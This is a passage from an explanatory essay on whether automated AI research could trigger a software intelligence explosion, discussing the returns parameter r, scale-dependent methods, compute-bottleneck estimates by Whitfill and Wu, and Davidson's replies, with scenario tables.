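Past growth in training runs can make estimates of r too high. That growth made scale-dependent innovations more valuable, and companies couldn't repeat it in a software-only explosion. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains the correction with hypothetical numbers.

1. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP.
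2. In 2026, it trains a better model with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3-fold.
4. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP.
5. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

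If research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, the correction lowers r from about 1.4 to 1.07, which removes most of the margin above the threshold. Davidson considers an effect of this size small, as it would be if r were 3.

The correction is larger over longer periods. Using figures from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 with growing compute, but every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A correction that large would lower an r of 1.4 to about 0.75. Davidson thinks companies probably compare their newest methods with recent ones every few months, which leaves much less time for growing compute to inflate the result. He wants them to publish the smaller-scale comparison.

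Scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that larger training runs may reveal entirely new sets of useful ideas. If an explosion began when companies could train with 10³² FLOP, there might be many methods to find that help at that scale but not at 10²⁷.

Automated researchers could have trouble finding methods that show a clear benefit only at larger scales, a problem that Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also raises. If 1,000 people share 10²⁷ FLOP a year for experiments, each gets 10²⁴. If a million agents share the same amount, each gets 10²¹. An agent working alone would then miss an idea that first shows a clear benefit at 10²³ FLOP. Agents could pool their budgets, but then they could run far fewer experiments.

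### Would a shortage of experiments stop the loop?

The compute-bottleneck objection goes further. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers sharing the same chips may add very little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which is how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more labour can largely make up for fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits progress, however much labour is added.

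The table shows the effect of a thousand times more labour with the same compute, if the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how much more compute per employee the companies used as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their first model, which counts all research compute alike, gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second, which counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

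The results differ because a unit of compute has become much cheaper, while an experiment near the size of the largest models has become more expensive. Neither result is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI, and they warn that this could make the second result badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. The first result fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

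Compute can matter a lot even without being a strict bottleneck. In the formula labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. AI multiplies only the labour, so r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. Counting experimental compute as a research input also changes the measured r. Suppose efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, staff 2.4-fold, and experimental compute 3.3-fold, the growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips overall. Then r is about 0.9, half the level required for acceleration.

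After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson (2026) replied to the objection in *Updates from METR report*. He argues that extra labour from AI has already made progress about twice as fast, although compute hasn't been growing any faster. That would rule out the strongest form of the objection, in which extra labour hardly helps at all. It also fits badly with the 0.5 row in the table, where no amount of labour could more than double research output. Cotra estimated the recent speed-up in methods at two- to threefold.

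Tadepalli's explanation of the speed-up only works if Anthropic's experiments grew faster too, and if they did, the reply is weaker. Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck later, and that progress might slow without larger training runs. He thinks a self-sustaining loop has become more likely but could "still go either way".

He also argues, using the example of reinforcement learning, that a cheap, high-impact discovery can raise r for a while by opening an area with many easy improvements. Part of the recent speed-up came because the same research effort began to produce more progress.

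Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, and *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are the best way to get it. For example, a company could give similar teams of agents different amounts of compute and compare what they find. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop never sustained itself, so a year's progress would take four to six months.

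### Four combinations

Progress can be continuous and still be so fast that people have very little time to react. In the example with an r of 1.89, efficiency eventually doubles in a week, but each model is only slightly more efficient than the one before it.

Progress may also be smooth in some abilities and abrupt in others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work. This acceleration could extend to mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, while skills that are harder to measure improve at the old pace.

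In the table, shallow researchers mainly find small adjustments, as in the apple-picking model, while deep researchers can also find ideas such as Muon or reasoning training.

| Cheap discoveries | Automated researchers | First effect | What probably follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Shallow | A small harvest, worth weeks or months of progress | Mostly continuous progress that depends on spending, with a new kind of AI as the main possible source of a jump |
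| Scarce | Deep | A short burst as agents find what people missed | A slowdown if r falls below its threshold, unless the agents invent a new kind of AI |
| Plentiful | Shallow | A growth spurt with each new generation of agents | Fairly continuous progress led by people, with an occasional jump if someone finds a very large overlooked idea |
| Plentiful | Deep | A lasting speed-up | A self-sustaining acceleration if experiments don't run short, possibly continuous but very fast |
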